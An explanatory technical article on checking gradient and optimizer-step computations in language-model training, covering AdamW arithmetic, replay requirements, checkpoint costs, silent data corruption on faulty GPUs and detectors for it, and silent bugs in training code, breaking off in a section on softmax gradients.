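# Checking Gradient and Optimizer-Step Computations in Neural Network Training: Spot Checks and Full Recomputation

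## What a training step computes and what it means to check one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeats a short computation, the training step, many thousands of times. Each step measures how badly the network does on a small batch of data, then adjusts the weights slightly in directions that should make it do better. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained this way.

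A training step can go wrong without triggering any error. A wrong update is a list of numbers of the same length as a correct one, and the next step builds on it. A developer looking for a fault, a customer who paid another firm to do the training, or a government enforcing rules on large training runs might want to check the computation. Shavit (2023) works out the government case in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The obvious check is to rerun some of the training and compare the results. What the rerun must reproduce depends on what goes into a step.

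### One step, in order

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could repeat any of its 80,957 training steps. The steps follow the usual outline, and the published numbers give a concrete example of it.

A step begins with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass the network transforms the tokens layer by layer, mostly by multiplying them with matrices of weights, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The loss boils these probabilities down to one number:

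$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next at position $i$. On text held out of training, OPEN-1B's loss fell from 6.59 to 2.58, which corresponds to a typical probability for the right token of about 1 in 730 at first and 1 in 13 at the end. Gensyn's training loss also has a small second term, with a weight of 0.0001, that keeps the network's outputs from growing too large. A verifier who forgot that term would get slightly different gradients from the ones Gensyn got.

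The backward pass works out how much the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. This list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. The method is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the last layer back to the first. For a layer that computes $Y = XW$ from inputs $X$ and weights $W$, the pass takes the slope $\partial L/\partial Y$ from the layer above and forms two matrix products:

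$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}W^{\top}$$

The product with $X^{\top}$ is the gradient for this layer's weights. Backpropagation passes the product with $W^{\top}$ to the layer below, so an error in that product can corrupt the gradient of every earlier layer.

One chip can't hold a whole batch, so many chips share it and average their gradients. OPEN-1B ran on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, eight to a machine, and for most of the run one step covered 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens. Each chip took four sequences at a time, did so six times and averaged the six gradients. The eight chips in a machine then averaged theirs, and finally the six machines did. (In exact arithmetic the order of these sums would not matter, but computers round after each addition, so it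 changes the last digits.)

Next comes clipping, a guard against freak batches. The trainer computes the length of the gradient $g$, meaning the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, and shrinks the whole gradient if that length exceeds a limit $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Gensyn set $c = 1$, and clipping took effect on 343 steps. A companion rule skipped five optimizer updates whenever the gradient's length before clipping exceeded 5. This happened twice, so a replay without the rule would make ten updates that the original run skipped. Clipping also makes each weight's update depend on the whole gradient, so one extremely large entry, whatever its cause, shrinks every other entry towards zero.

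### The optimizer update, by hand

What remains is to turn the gradient into new weights. The simplest rule would subtract a small multiple of it. Large models generally use optimizers with a memory, and the best known for this purpose is AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For each weight $\theta$ it carries two running averages from step to step: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. This is the version in PyTorch's *AdamW*, part of a widely used software library:

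$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero at each step. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly the influence of older gradients fades from the averages, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. This correction fades as the step counter $t$ grows.

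As an example, suppose a single weight is 0.5 at step 1,000, with carried averages $m = 0.002$ and $v = 0.000064$ and a new gradient of 0.028. The settings are $\gamma = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The bias correction is negligible by this point, and so is $\epsilon$.

- New $m$: 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.0046
- New $v$: 0.95 × 0.000064 + 0.05 × 0.028² = 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01
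- Decay: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005
- Gradient part: 0.001 × 0.0046 / 0.01 = 0.00046
- New weight: 0.5 − 0.00005 − 0.00046 = 0.49949

If a verifier has the right weight and gradient but not the optimizer state, and restarts the averages and the step counter from zero, the corrected averages become 0.028 and 0.028². The first divided by the square root of the second is 1, so the weight becomes 0.49895, having moved about twice as far as it should have. A verifier therefore can't replay AdamW exactly from a checkpoint that holds only weights.

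The name of the optimizer isn't enough either. In Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, the learning rate does not multiply the decay term, so with the same settings (and their extra schedule multiplier at 1) the weight would lose a tenth of its value in one step and end at 0.44954. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), a theoretical paper on optimizers, handles decay as PyTorch does but leaves out the correction for the zero start. "The usual settings" is also ambiguous, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay for language models, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common choice, which is also PyTorch's default.

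DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, trained most weights of its V4 models with a newer optimizer called Muon and kept AdamW for the rest, such as the layers that take in tokens and predict them. Muon keeps one running average instead of AdamW's two, which makes checkpoints smaller, but it needs the gradient of an entire weight matrix to update any entry. With AdamW, by contrast, once clipping is done, anyone who has a weight's four numbers ($\theta$, $m$, $v$ and $g$), the step counter and the settings can check that weight alone, as above.

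### What a replay needs

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, writes a training step as a function that takes weights and a batch and returns new weights. A whole run is then a chain of such functions, and the starting weights plus the list of data items determine the end. In practice the function has more inputs than those two, and Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, lists many of them in an appendix. Combining that list with the one from OPEN-1B gives roughly this:

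- the weights at the start of the step, and the order in which the file stores them;
- the optimizer state, including the step counter;
- the batch, with exactly the same tokens in the same order. OPEN-1B's saved data position even includes the leftover text waiting in a buffer;
- the random numbers. A seed alone may not settle them, because different makes of chip can produce different sequences from the same seed;
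- the code, which covers the network's layout, every term of the loss, the clipping and skipping rules, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer variant;
- the numerical settings: how many bits each number has, and the order of additions within a chip and between machines.

Training on images adds another item to save, since trainers often crop or flip the images at random. The checking scheme for scientific work in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the state of those random alterations in each checkpoint, along with the weights, optimizer state and batch order.

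The last items on the list are easy to lose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attempt to re-run published training runs from the research institute Ai2. The released checkpoints came without training settings, so the researchers had to recover them from Ai2's scripts. They matched the starting weights exactly, and the data order too, but their reproduction still drifted away from the released model. A second run differed from their first by a similar amount.

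Recomputation can still serve as a check if the replay starts from the same saved state as the original computation. Nguyen and colleagues come close to saying that it can't for whole runs, because two honest runs from different random starting weights end in different places. That is a reason not to train a second model and compare the two, but it doesn't rule out replay, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves replay short stretches. Donaghy and colleagues built a run that is bitwise reproducible even on different kinds of chip, though it takes roughly five times as long as with ordinary optimized software. Without such measures, as *OVIG* (2026) notes of its own replay scheme, an honest trainer and an honest verifier can end up with slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

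### Two questions about a step

If the replay matches, the verifier knows that the machine performed the specified computation, but running the same code again cannot show whether the specification itself is correct.

In an earlier training run for OPEN-1B, Gensyn's code for the backward pass returned a gradient of zero for part of the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another). Anyone who replayed a step of that run with the same code would have got the same zeros, bit for bit, and passed the step as correct. The developers found the fault when they investigated why the overall size of the gradient had been slowly rising from about 116 billion tokens into training.

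Errors come from three sources. One is hardware failure, which sometimes takes the form of silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. In that case the specification is fine, and rerunning the step on a working chip will give a different result from the original. DeepSeek says it made its training deterministic partly to help debug hardware and software faults. When a faithful rerun gives identical bits, any difference is evidence of a fault.

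At least when the declared code is the specification, replay reproduces mistakes in the code rather than detecting them. Finding them requires an independent statement of what the code should compute, such as a formula or a second implementation.

Replaying training steps can expose some kinds of tampering but not others. If a trainer secretly swaps the data or alters the gradients, the run departs from the declared specification, and a replay of the affected steps can expose it. But if a trainer openly declares poisoned data, as one innocent-looking file among thousands, and trains on it as declared, a replay won't expose the poisoning. Berghoff says his method shows which data the trainer used and leaves the soundness of the data to other tests. Similarly, the scheme from Nguyen and colleagues checks that a run followed its posted plan, regardless of the search that produced the plan.

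The verifier also chooses how much to replay. In full recomputation, it replays every step. Berghoff points out that checking every interval between checkpoints is equivalent, since each interval begins where the previous one ended. Full recomputation gives the strongest answer available to the first question, but, as Shavit objects, it takes as much computing as the original run. A spot check replays only a sample of steps or intervals, which reduces the computing in proportion to what is skipped but can miss errors there. If the trainer may be dishonest, a spot check also needs a commitment, so that the trainer can't rewrite the records after learning which intervals the verifier picked.

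### The example run

Comparing the overhead of different checks requires a fixed example. The example run trains a model with 10 billion weights, using AdamW, for 100,000 steps of one million tokens each, or 100 billion tokens in total. The trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, as Gensyn did, which divides the run into 1,000 intervals.

Its computing cost follows from the matrix products. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass has two products of the same size, which makes 4 more. The total is about 6 operations per weight per token:

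$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{6} = 6 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations per step}$$

The rule is approximate and leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which uses no weights. The speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report imply about 11 billion operations per token for their 1.61 billion weights, or about 7 per weight. The optimizer update adds very little computation, with perhaps 15 operations per weight per step, compared with 6 million for the forward and backward passes.

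| | One step | One interval | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Operations | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| One H100 at full speed | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 69 days |
| One H100 at 40% of full speed | 2.5 minutes | 4.2 hours | 174 days |
| Checkpoints saved | none | 120 GB | 120 TB |

The full speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Shavit uses for an H100. Forty percent is about what Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary optimized software on a single machine.

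A checkpoint stores 12 bytes per weight, with 4 for the weight's 32-bit value and 4 for each of the two running averages. For ten billion weights, each checkpoint takes 120 GB, and a thousand checkpoints take 120 TB. The saved starting state adds another 120 GB, and the random-number state and data position add very little. Gensyn stored its weights in 16 bits and the averages in 32, which would reduce each checkpoint in this example to 100 GB.

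This is a small run by 2026 standards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that comes to about 10²⁵ operations, some 1,600 times as many as in the example. A checkpoint would take about 19 TB at 12 bytes per weight, only 160 times as much as the example's, because its size depends on all the weights, not just those used for a given token.

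The spacing of checkpoints is also a choice. To check one randomly chosen step of the example run, a verifier must start from the preceding checkpoint and replay 50 steps on average. Saving after every step would avoid this extra replay but take 12,000 TB of storage. Saving every 1,000 steps would take only 12 TB, but the shortest segment between checkpoints would take ten times as much computation to replay. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), uses a much closer spacing because its checkpoints are only 39 MB. Saving every five steps left about 28 steps to replay per audit, while saving every one or two steps exceeded the scheme's 2 percent limit on online overhead.

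## Hardware faults that corrupt gradients and optimizer state

Computer chips occasionally produce wrong results. In silent data corruption, nothing flags the error, so the training step uses the wrong result.

### Why error-correcting memory misses it

Chips in data centers protect their memory with error-correcting codes. When the hardware writes a number to memory, it also stores extra bits computed from that number, and it checks that the two still agree when it reads the number back. The common codes repair one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists three gaps in this protection: three or more flips at once, unprotected communication paths, and errors that arise during a computation. The last gap matters most here. If a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 4 as 13, the memory stores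 13 along with the correct extra bits for 13, so the check passes when the number is read back.

Memory faults can also go uncorrected. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one incident at the Chinese company ByteDance to a single flipped bit in the memory of a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training). The memory's error-correcting code should have repaired the flipped bit.

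Averaging spreads the error to every chip. Suppose 48 chips share a batch and one of them computes 4,800 for a gradient entry whose true value is 0.01. The average comes out at about 100, and all 48 chips apply it. Clipping the gradient to a norm of 1 then divides every entry by about 100, so the correct entries lose 99 percent of their size. All copies of the weights still agree, because every chip applied the same wrong update. Altenbernd and colleagues make this point about an earlier proposal to catch faults by comparing checksums of the weights across machines.

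They also found that clipping can set the entire gradient to zero. This happens when an entry is so large that the computed length of the gradient overflows to infinity, which makes the clipping factor $c/\infty = 0$. AdamW then updates the weights using only its running average of earlier gradients, and the work of every machine on that batch is lost.

### How often it happens

The best-known rates of silent data corruption in training are a few years old. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both Google's and Meta's. Google estimated in its first Gemini report, from December 2023, that an event occurred every week or two. In July 2024, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) nevertheless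 describes the training as very stable, with few loss spikes, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware was fine.

ByteDance has since run a detector inside its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues report 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents led to a visible training failure.

The example run needs about 4,200 GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, it would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of any incident, while a run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which takes 1,600 times as much computing, would have three or four on average. These averages are a bit misleading for small runs, though, because the faults cluster on a few bad chips, and someone who rents one could have many incidents.

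### Twenty-three defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such chips, covering 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's production cluster. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 turned up in live training jobs, where they either crashed the program or produced anomalies such as loss spikes.

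The crashes looked like software bugs. In one, a fault occurred while the program was sorting tokens between the parts of a model that would process them. The fault left two lists with different lengths, and a few lines later the program stopped with an error about mismatched shapes, although the code at that line was correct. Engineers tend to look for a bug first in such cases, and Zheng and colleagues say the search can take days or weeks before anyone suspects the hardware.

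Loss spikes are harder to interpret, since healthy runs have them too. In one case ByteDance's engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint:

- Runs 1 and 2 both spiked, which looked like a reproducible problem in the code or data.
- Runs 3 and 4 went through without trouble.
- Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at completely different steps from the earlier failures.

A coding error would normally occur at the same point each time. The engineers stopped the job, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

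Tests before deployment caught only 25 percent of the faults. Another 25 percent appeared within two months, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. If so, a test on delivery will miss many faults because they haven't developed yet.

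A hardware fault may affect only certain operations on certain numbers. Four of the GPUs first went wrong in matrix multiplication. All four multiplied correctly in the two 16-bit formats that Zheng and colleagues tried, but three failed in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit. This matters for optimizer state because trainers commonly keep AdamW's running averages in 32 bits. In another test, which varied the size of the input numbers, one GPU made errors only within particular ranges, and its errors were below 0.001. Temperature, clock speed, memory-error counts and the chip's status registers looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

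This explains why synthetic stress tests, which mostly run generic matrix products in a loop, miss most defective GPUs. The vendor's diagnostic tools found 30 percent of the defective GPUs, a popular stress test called GPU-Burn found 20 percent, and a research tool that searches for fault-prone inputs found 37.5 percent.

### What plain replay costs when a fault is rare

Another way to find a faulty GPU is to replay the training that went wrong, with the same model and data, until the fault recurs. One replay is enough if the GPU fails every time, but Zheng and colleagues found GPUs whose failure rates ranged from 100 percent of replays down to 0.000001 percent, or one in 100 million.

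They estimated the cost for a range of fault rates, where the rate is how often the fault visibly changes the loss. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last converts the debugging cost into steps of the example run.

| Fault rate | Retraining, share of full run | Debugging, share of full run | Debugging in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011% | 0.029% | 29 steps |
| 10% | 0.020% | 0.29% | 290 steps |
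| 1% | 0.110% | 2.9% | 2,900 steps |
| 0.1% | 1.51% | 29% | 29,000 steps |
| 0.01% | 1.51% | 290% | 290,000 steps |

A fault that shows up in one replay out of $n$ takes about $n$ replays to see once, so debugging it takes $n$ times 0.029 percent of the run's compute. At one in 10,000, that is 2.9 times the compute of the whole run, or about 500 days on a single H100 for the example run. Discarding the model and training it twice more on other machines would take less. The compute needed for retraining grows more slowly with $n$ because it covers only the work that the fault spoiled. Zheng and colleagues call the estimates optimistic and say that the real overhead was a lot higher.

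The loss can be slow to reveal hardware faults. In one experiment, altering 10 percent of tensor values (the arrays of numbers inside the network) by up to 10 percent initially changed the loss by less than 5 percent. On defective GPUs, the first wrong value appeared well before the loss changed. Comparing tensor values should therefore find a fault in fewer replays, but checking every operation made training nearly eight times as slow. It also affected the faults themselves, as two GPUs made fewer errors under close observation, presumably because the measurements changed the timing on the chip.

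### SDCHunter: replay on two halves of the cluster

ByteDance's SDCHunter system checks for hardware faults by comparing a few numbers everywhere and all the numbers only where there is reason to. It relies on the way large training jobs divide their work. Groups of machines each hold a full copy of the model and process different data. Each group splits the model's layers across successive sets of machines, called pipeline stages, which pass their results along.

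After an alert such as a loss spike, SDCHunter works as follows:

1. It splits the cluster into two halves, each with half of the groups, and loads the latest checkpoint on both.
2. Both halves train on the same batches. At each boundary between pipeline stages, the software reduces the numbers passing through to a short hash.
3. It compares the hashes from the two halves. Healthy hardware gives identical ones, so a mismatch points to a faulty group. If two halves disagree and it isn't clear which is right, a third replica on spare machines breaks the tie.
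4. The scheduler removes the faulty group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.
5. Offline, the suspect group and a healthy one repeat the problematic step with hashes for every layer. The first tensor that differs identifies the GPU.

The first comparison covers fewer than 100 steps, and the job is running again within an hour. Finding the individual faulty GPU takes less than another hour and doesn't delay training. In the example run, 100 steps on each of two replicas would take about 8 GPU-hours. The hashes slowed training by about 3 percent, with measurements ranging from 1.14 percent for a 150-billion-weight model on 512 GPUs to 3.9 percent for a 50-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs.

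All of this requires training to be bitwise reproducible, so ByteDance fixes the order of additions and communication during normal training too. Zheng and colleagues measured that this slowed training by less than 0.01 percent. Gensyn accepted a much larger slowdown for OPEN-1B because it wanted identical bits on different kinds of chip.

By mid-2026, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents. Zheng and colleagues report 100 percent coverage of confirmed defective GPUs, but I would discount that figure if the list of confirmed GPUs came largely from SDCHunter itself.

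It detected 91 percent of artificially injected faults, with an average delay of three steps. Monitoring the loss detected 16 percent of the same faults, with an average delay of 127 steps.

The 100-step comparison suits the more frequent faults, because a GPU that errs once in millions of replays will almost certainly pass it. SDCHunter also starts only once something looks wrong, but 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded caused no visible failure.

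### Training on faulty machines on purpose

Ma and colleagues studied how much harm unnoticed errors do, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using software that gives identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the faults. They measured these differences at three levels.

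At the finest level, the researchers compared the output of every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of each layer), then replaced the faulty server's outputs with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. The model had 16 layers, each the same size as those in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors in this setting. The worst computed 2.9 percent of the values in the forward pass of attention incorrectly, while another had an error rate below one in 100 trillion. Errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods, and some wrong values were off by factors of hundreds or thousands.

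For single steps, Ma and colleagues let the errors run through the forward and backward pass, compared the gradients, and then reset the faulty server's weights. The measure was the size of the error relative to the true gradient:

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{faulty}} - g_{\text{true}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{true}} \rVert}$$

The worst value for any server at any step was 5.1 percent, and most servers stayed below 2 percent.

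Finally, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the errors. During training from scratch, the loss curves on all 15 faulty servers looked the same as on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy servers. One server made no error until about step 450, and then its weights drifted about as fast as those on servers that had made errors far more often. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mostly just triggers the drift, and that training itself drives two runs apart once they differ at all.

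A drifted model can still be accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six question-answering tasks, and most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one task, a faulty server had a loss spike near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy server's model. Other servers had loss spikes midway through training on the same task and recovered.

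A harmless fault and a harmful one can therefore look much alike to a verifier who compares weights, and a good final score doesn't show that the computation was right.

Each faulty server in the experiment did all the training for its model, whereas in a large job thousands of healthy machines would dilute the faulty server's gradients. On the other hand, the runs were short and small, and none of the training from scratch produced a loss spike, though large production runs do have them. Measuring also seems to have suppressed some faults. One server rarely erred when the researchers compared results at every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step.

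### Which errors do lasting damage

Real faulty machines can't show what happens when a particular number goes wrong at a particular moment. For that, researchers inject faults themselves.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the bfloat16 inputs to matrix multiplications while training Llama-type models on one GPU. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and only flips in the exponent noticeably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, but some in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$, or to infinity.

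More frequent faults raised the loss more. In the researchers' smallest model, which has 60 million weights, the loss after 1,000 steps without faults was 4.30. It was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.30 with a fault in one step in a thousand. These fault rates are far higher than any in production, and the researchers describe them as stress tests.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a fault's location affects training. They used two small models, with 135 million and 124 million weights, and at 1 percent of steps corrupted 100,000 values in one part of the network. For each part, they recorded the largest jump in the loss and the difference remaining at the end.

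In the forward pass, an error's effect depended heavily on where it occurred. Attention computes queries and keys, which determine which tokens draw on which others, and values, which carry the information itself. Errors in the values or the feed-forward block caused the biggest jumps in the loss, but these faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. This is probably because attention turns queries and keys into proportions between 0 and 1, so even an enormous error produces an ordinary-looking number, and the network learns while attending to the wrong tokens.

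This is somewhat at odds with Altenbernd and colleagues, who found the forward pass fairly robust. But they corrupted far fewer numbers, and they also saw extreme values in the step that multiplies queries by keys.

In the backward pass, the effect of a bit flip depended on the gradient's exponent and hardly at all on the flip's location. Flipping exponent bit $j$ of a bfloat16 number, counting from zero, multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For example, a gradient entry of 0.000001 has a 0 in exponent bit 4, so flipping that bit multiplies the entry by 65,536 and gives 0.066. An entry of 0.033 has a 1 in the same bit, so the flip divides it by 65,536 and leaves almost nothing. Flips that make an entry huge are more harmful because they affect the whole update, whereas losing one entry does little harm.

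### How long a corrupted running average lasts

A wrong gradient is discarded after one step, but it keeps affecting later updates through AdamW's second running average, $v$. AdamW divides each update by the square root of $v$, so a weight whose $v$ is 10,000 times too large gets updates about 100 times too small.

It doesn't take a spectacular error to cause this. Suppose that the gradient in the example run has length 1, spread evenly over its 10 billion weights. Each entry is then about 0.00001, and a typical $v$ is $10^{-10}$. Now a fault turns one entry into 0.032. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the value that Altenbernd and colleagues used, this adds

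$$0.001 \times 0.032^2 \approx 10^{-6}$$

to $v$, which is 10,000 times its normal value. The length of the whole gradient only rises from 1 to 1.0005, so clipping does practically nothing.

At first the weight gets a push in the wrong direction, because the faulty entry is also in the first running average, $m$. That fades within about 50 steps. The excess in $v$ shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step:

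$$\frac{v_t}{v_{\text{normal}}} \approx 1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.999^t$$

| Steps after the fault | $v$ compared with normal | Update compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 times | 1% |
| 2,300 | 1,000 times | 3% |
| 4,600 | 101 times | 10% |
| 6,900 | 11 times | 30% |
| 9,200 | 2 times | 71% |
| 11,500 | 1.1 times | 95% |

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a 10,000-fold excess in $v$ takes about 9,200 steps, or 9 percent of the run, to shrink to the size of the normal value. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it takes only about 180 steps. An infinite $v$ never recovers, because multiplying infinity by 0.999 still gives infinity. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen with clipping turned off, when a single corrupted gradient stopped their model from learning.

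One slow weight among 10 billion is harmless, but a defective chip may corrupt a whole block of weights. The fault also affects replay because the next 92 checkpoints of the example run all contain the inflated average. A verifier who replays a later interval starts from the corrupted state, reproduces the trainer's result exactly and passes it. Only a replay of the interval in which the fault occurred can expose the fault.

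### Recomputing a suspicious step at once

It is therefore much better to catch a fault immediately, while the state before the step is still available. Google did this for the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Whenever a step's metrics looked suspicious, the system repeated the step and compared checksums from each chip. About 0.25 percent of steps triggered a repeat, and 6 percent of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. Engineers could identify a faulty chip within minutes, which had sometimes taken many hours in earlier runs. At the same rate of repeats, the example run would recompute 250 steps, using about 10 GPU-hours.

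What should count as suspicious? Altenbernd and colleagues propose to watch the updates rather than the gradients. Their measure $R_t$ is the typical size of an update at step $t$, taken over whichever group of weights is moving most. They repeat the step if

$$\lvert R_t - R_{t-1} \rvert > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the early part of training, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient's length before clipping, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, a rise of 100 in the gradient's length puts the threshold at twice the average change, and a rise of 1 puts it at 20 times. An infinite or undefined gradient length always triggers a repeat.

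Tests of this method used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each trained for 10,000 steps with faults about once every 100 steps. In the largest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The smaller models also recovered fully. Without recomputation, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1 percent.

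The researchers picked the faults in that test for their large effect. The single inflated average in the example above would go unnoticed, since a rise of 0.0005 in the gradient's length puts the threshold at about 900 times the average change.

Xia and colleagues instead choose a protection for each kind of error based on how it behaves. Their system, TrainSDC, computes queries and keys twice and compares the results, because errors there are hard to detect from their effects. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it checks for unusual jumps in the size of the numbers and repeats the step if it finds one. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ and later divides the gradients by the same number. In exact arithmetic this leaves the final gradients unchanged, but the scaling moves small gradients into a range where a flipped exponent bit tends to shrink them. For example, an entry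 of 0.000001 becomes 0.033. The highest exponent bit is an exception because it is 0 for every number below 2, so flipping it makes the number larger.

On models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, TrainSDC kept the final loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run, even with faults that made unprotected training break down. It slowed training by 1.65 percent on the Llama model and 6.76 percent on the Qwen model. Xia and colleagues also ran the detector from Altenbernd and colleagues and measured a slowdown of 11 to 12 percent, rather than 1 percent. They timed steps without faults, so the difference doesn't come from rerunning corrupted steps. The overhead evidently depends a lot on the setup.

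Both teams switched their artificial faults off during the repeat, but real faults may persist. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in every replay. Repeating a step on such a GPU could produce another wrong result, so the repeat should run on a different one.

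## Mistakes in loss, gradient and optimizer code, and tests that find them

Unlike a hardware fault, a coding mistake gives the same wrong result on every chip, so a replay with the same code reproduces it.

In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a bug that engineers at Amazon encountered with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The software for loading the model swapped the rows and columns of one set of weight matrices. The matrices were square, so the swapped versions had the right shape and raised no error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than guessing, since giving equal probability to a million possible tokens would yield a loss of only 13.8. The loss then fell, and the run passed a check for stable training. Replaying the run with the same loading code would have reproduced the starting loss of 17.08.

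Wen and colleagues tested three training frameworks with five recent models and found 61 problems. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued with no error message and a falling loss. The team caught 29 of these by comparing one part of the training with a reference that didn't come from the code under test, such as the model's official files, a formula or an independent implementation. They argue that comparing two runs of the same framework under different settings is a weaker test, because both runs use the same code for a new model and therefore share its mistakes.

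Some of the silent problems were in the optimizer. In one case, AdamW updated weights stored in bfloat16 at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight plus 0.000005 rounds back to the same weight. Recomputing the update in 64 bits reveals the missing change, but replaying it in bfloat16 does not, because the same rounding happens again.

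Another of these mistakes might instead lead a verifier to accuse an honest trainer. When training of the model GLM-5.3-Flash resumed from a checkpoint with its optimizer state held in ordinary computer memory, the software failed to restore the optimizer's step counter. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 percent. A replay also starts from a checkpoint, so a verifier using this software could get a different loss from the trainer's for the same reason.

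### A gradient that rounds to zero

Mistakes can sit in code that nearly everyone uses. The last layer of a language model gives each possible token a raw score $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss for each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the right token $t$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad g_k = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]$$

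The probabilities sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero. The upward push on the correct token equals the total downward push on the others.

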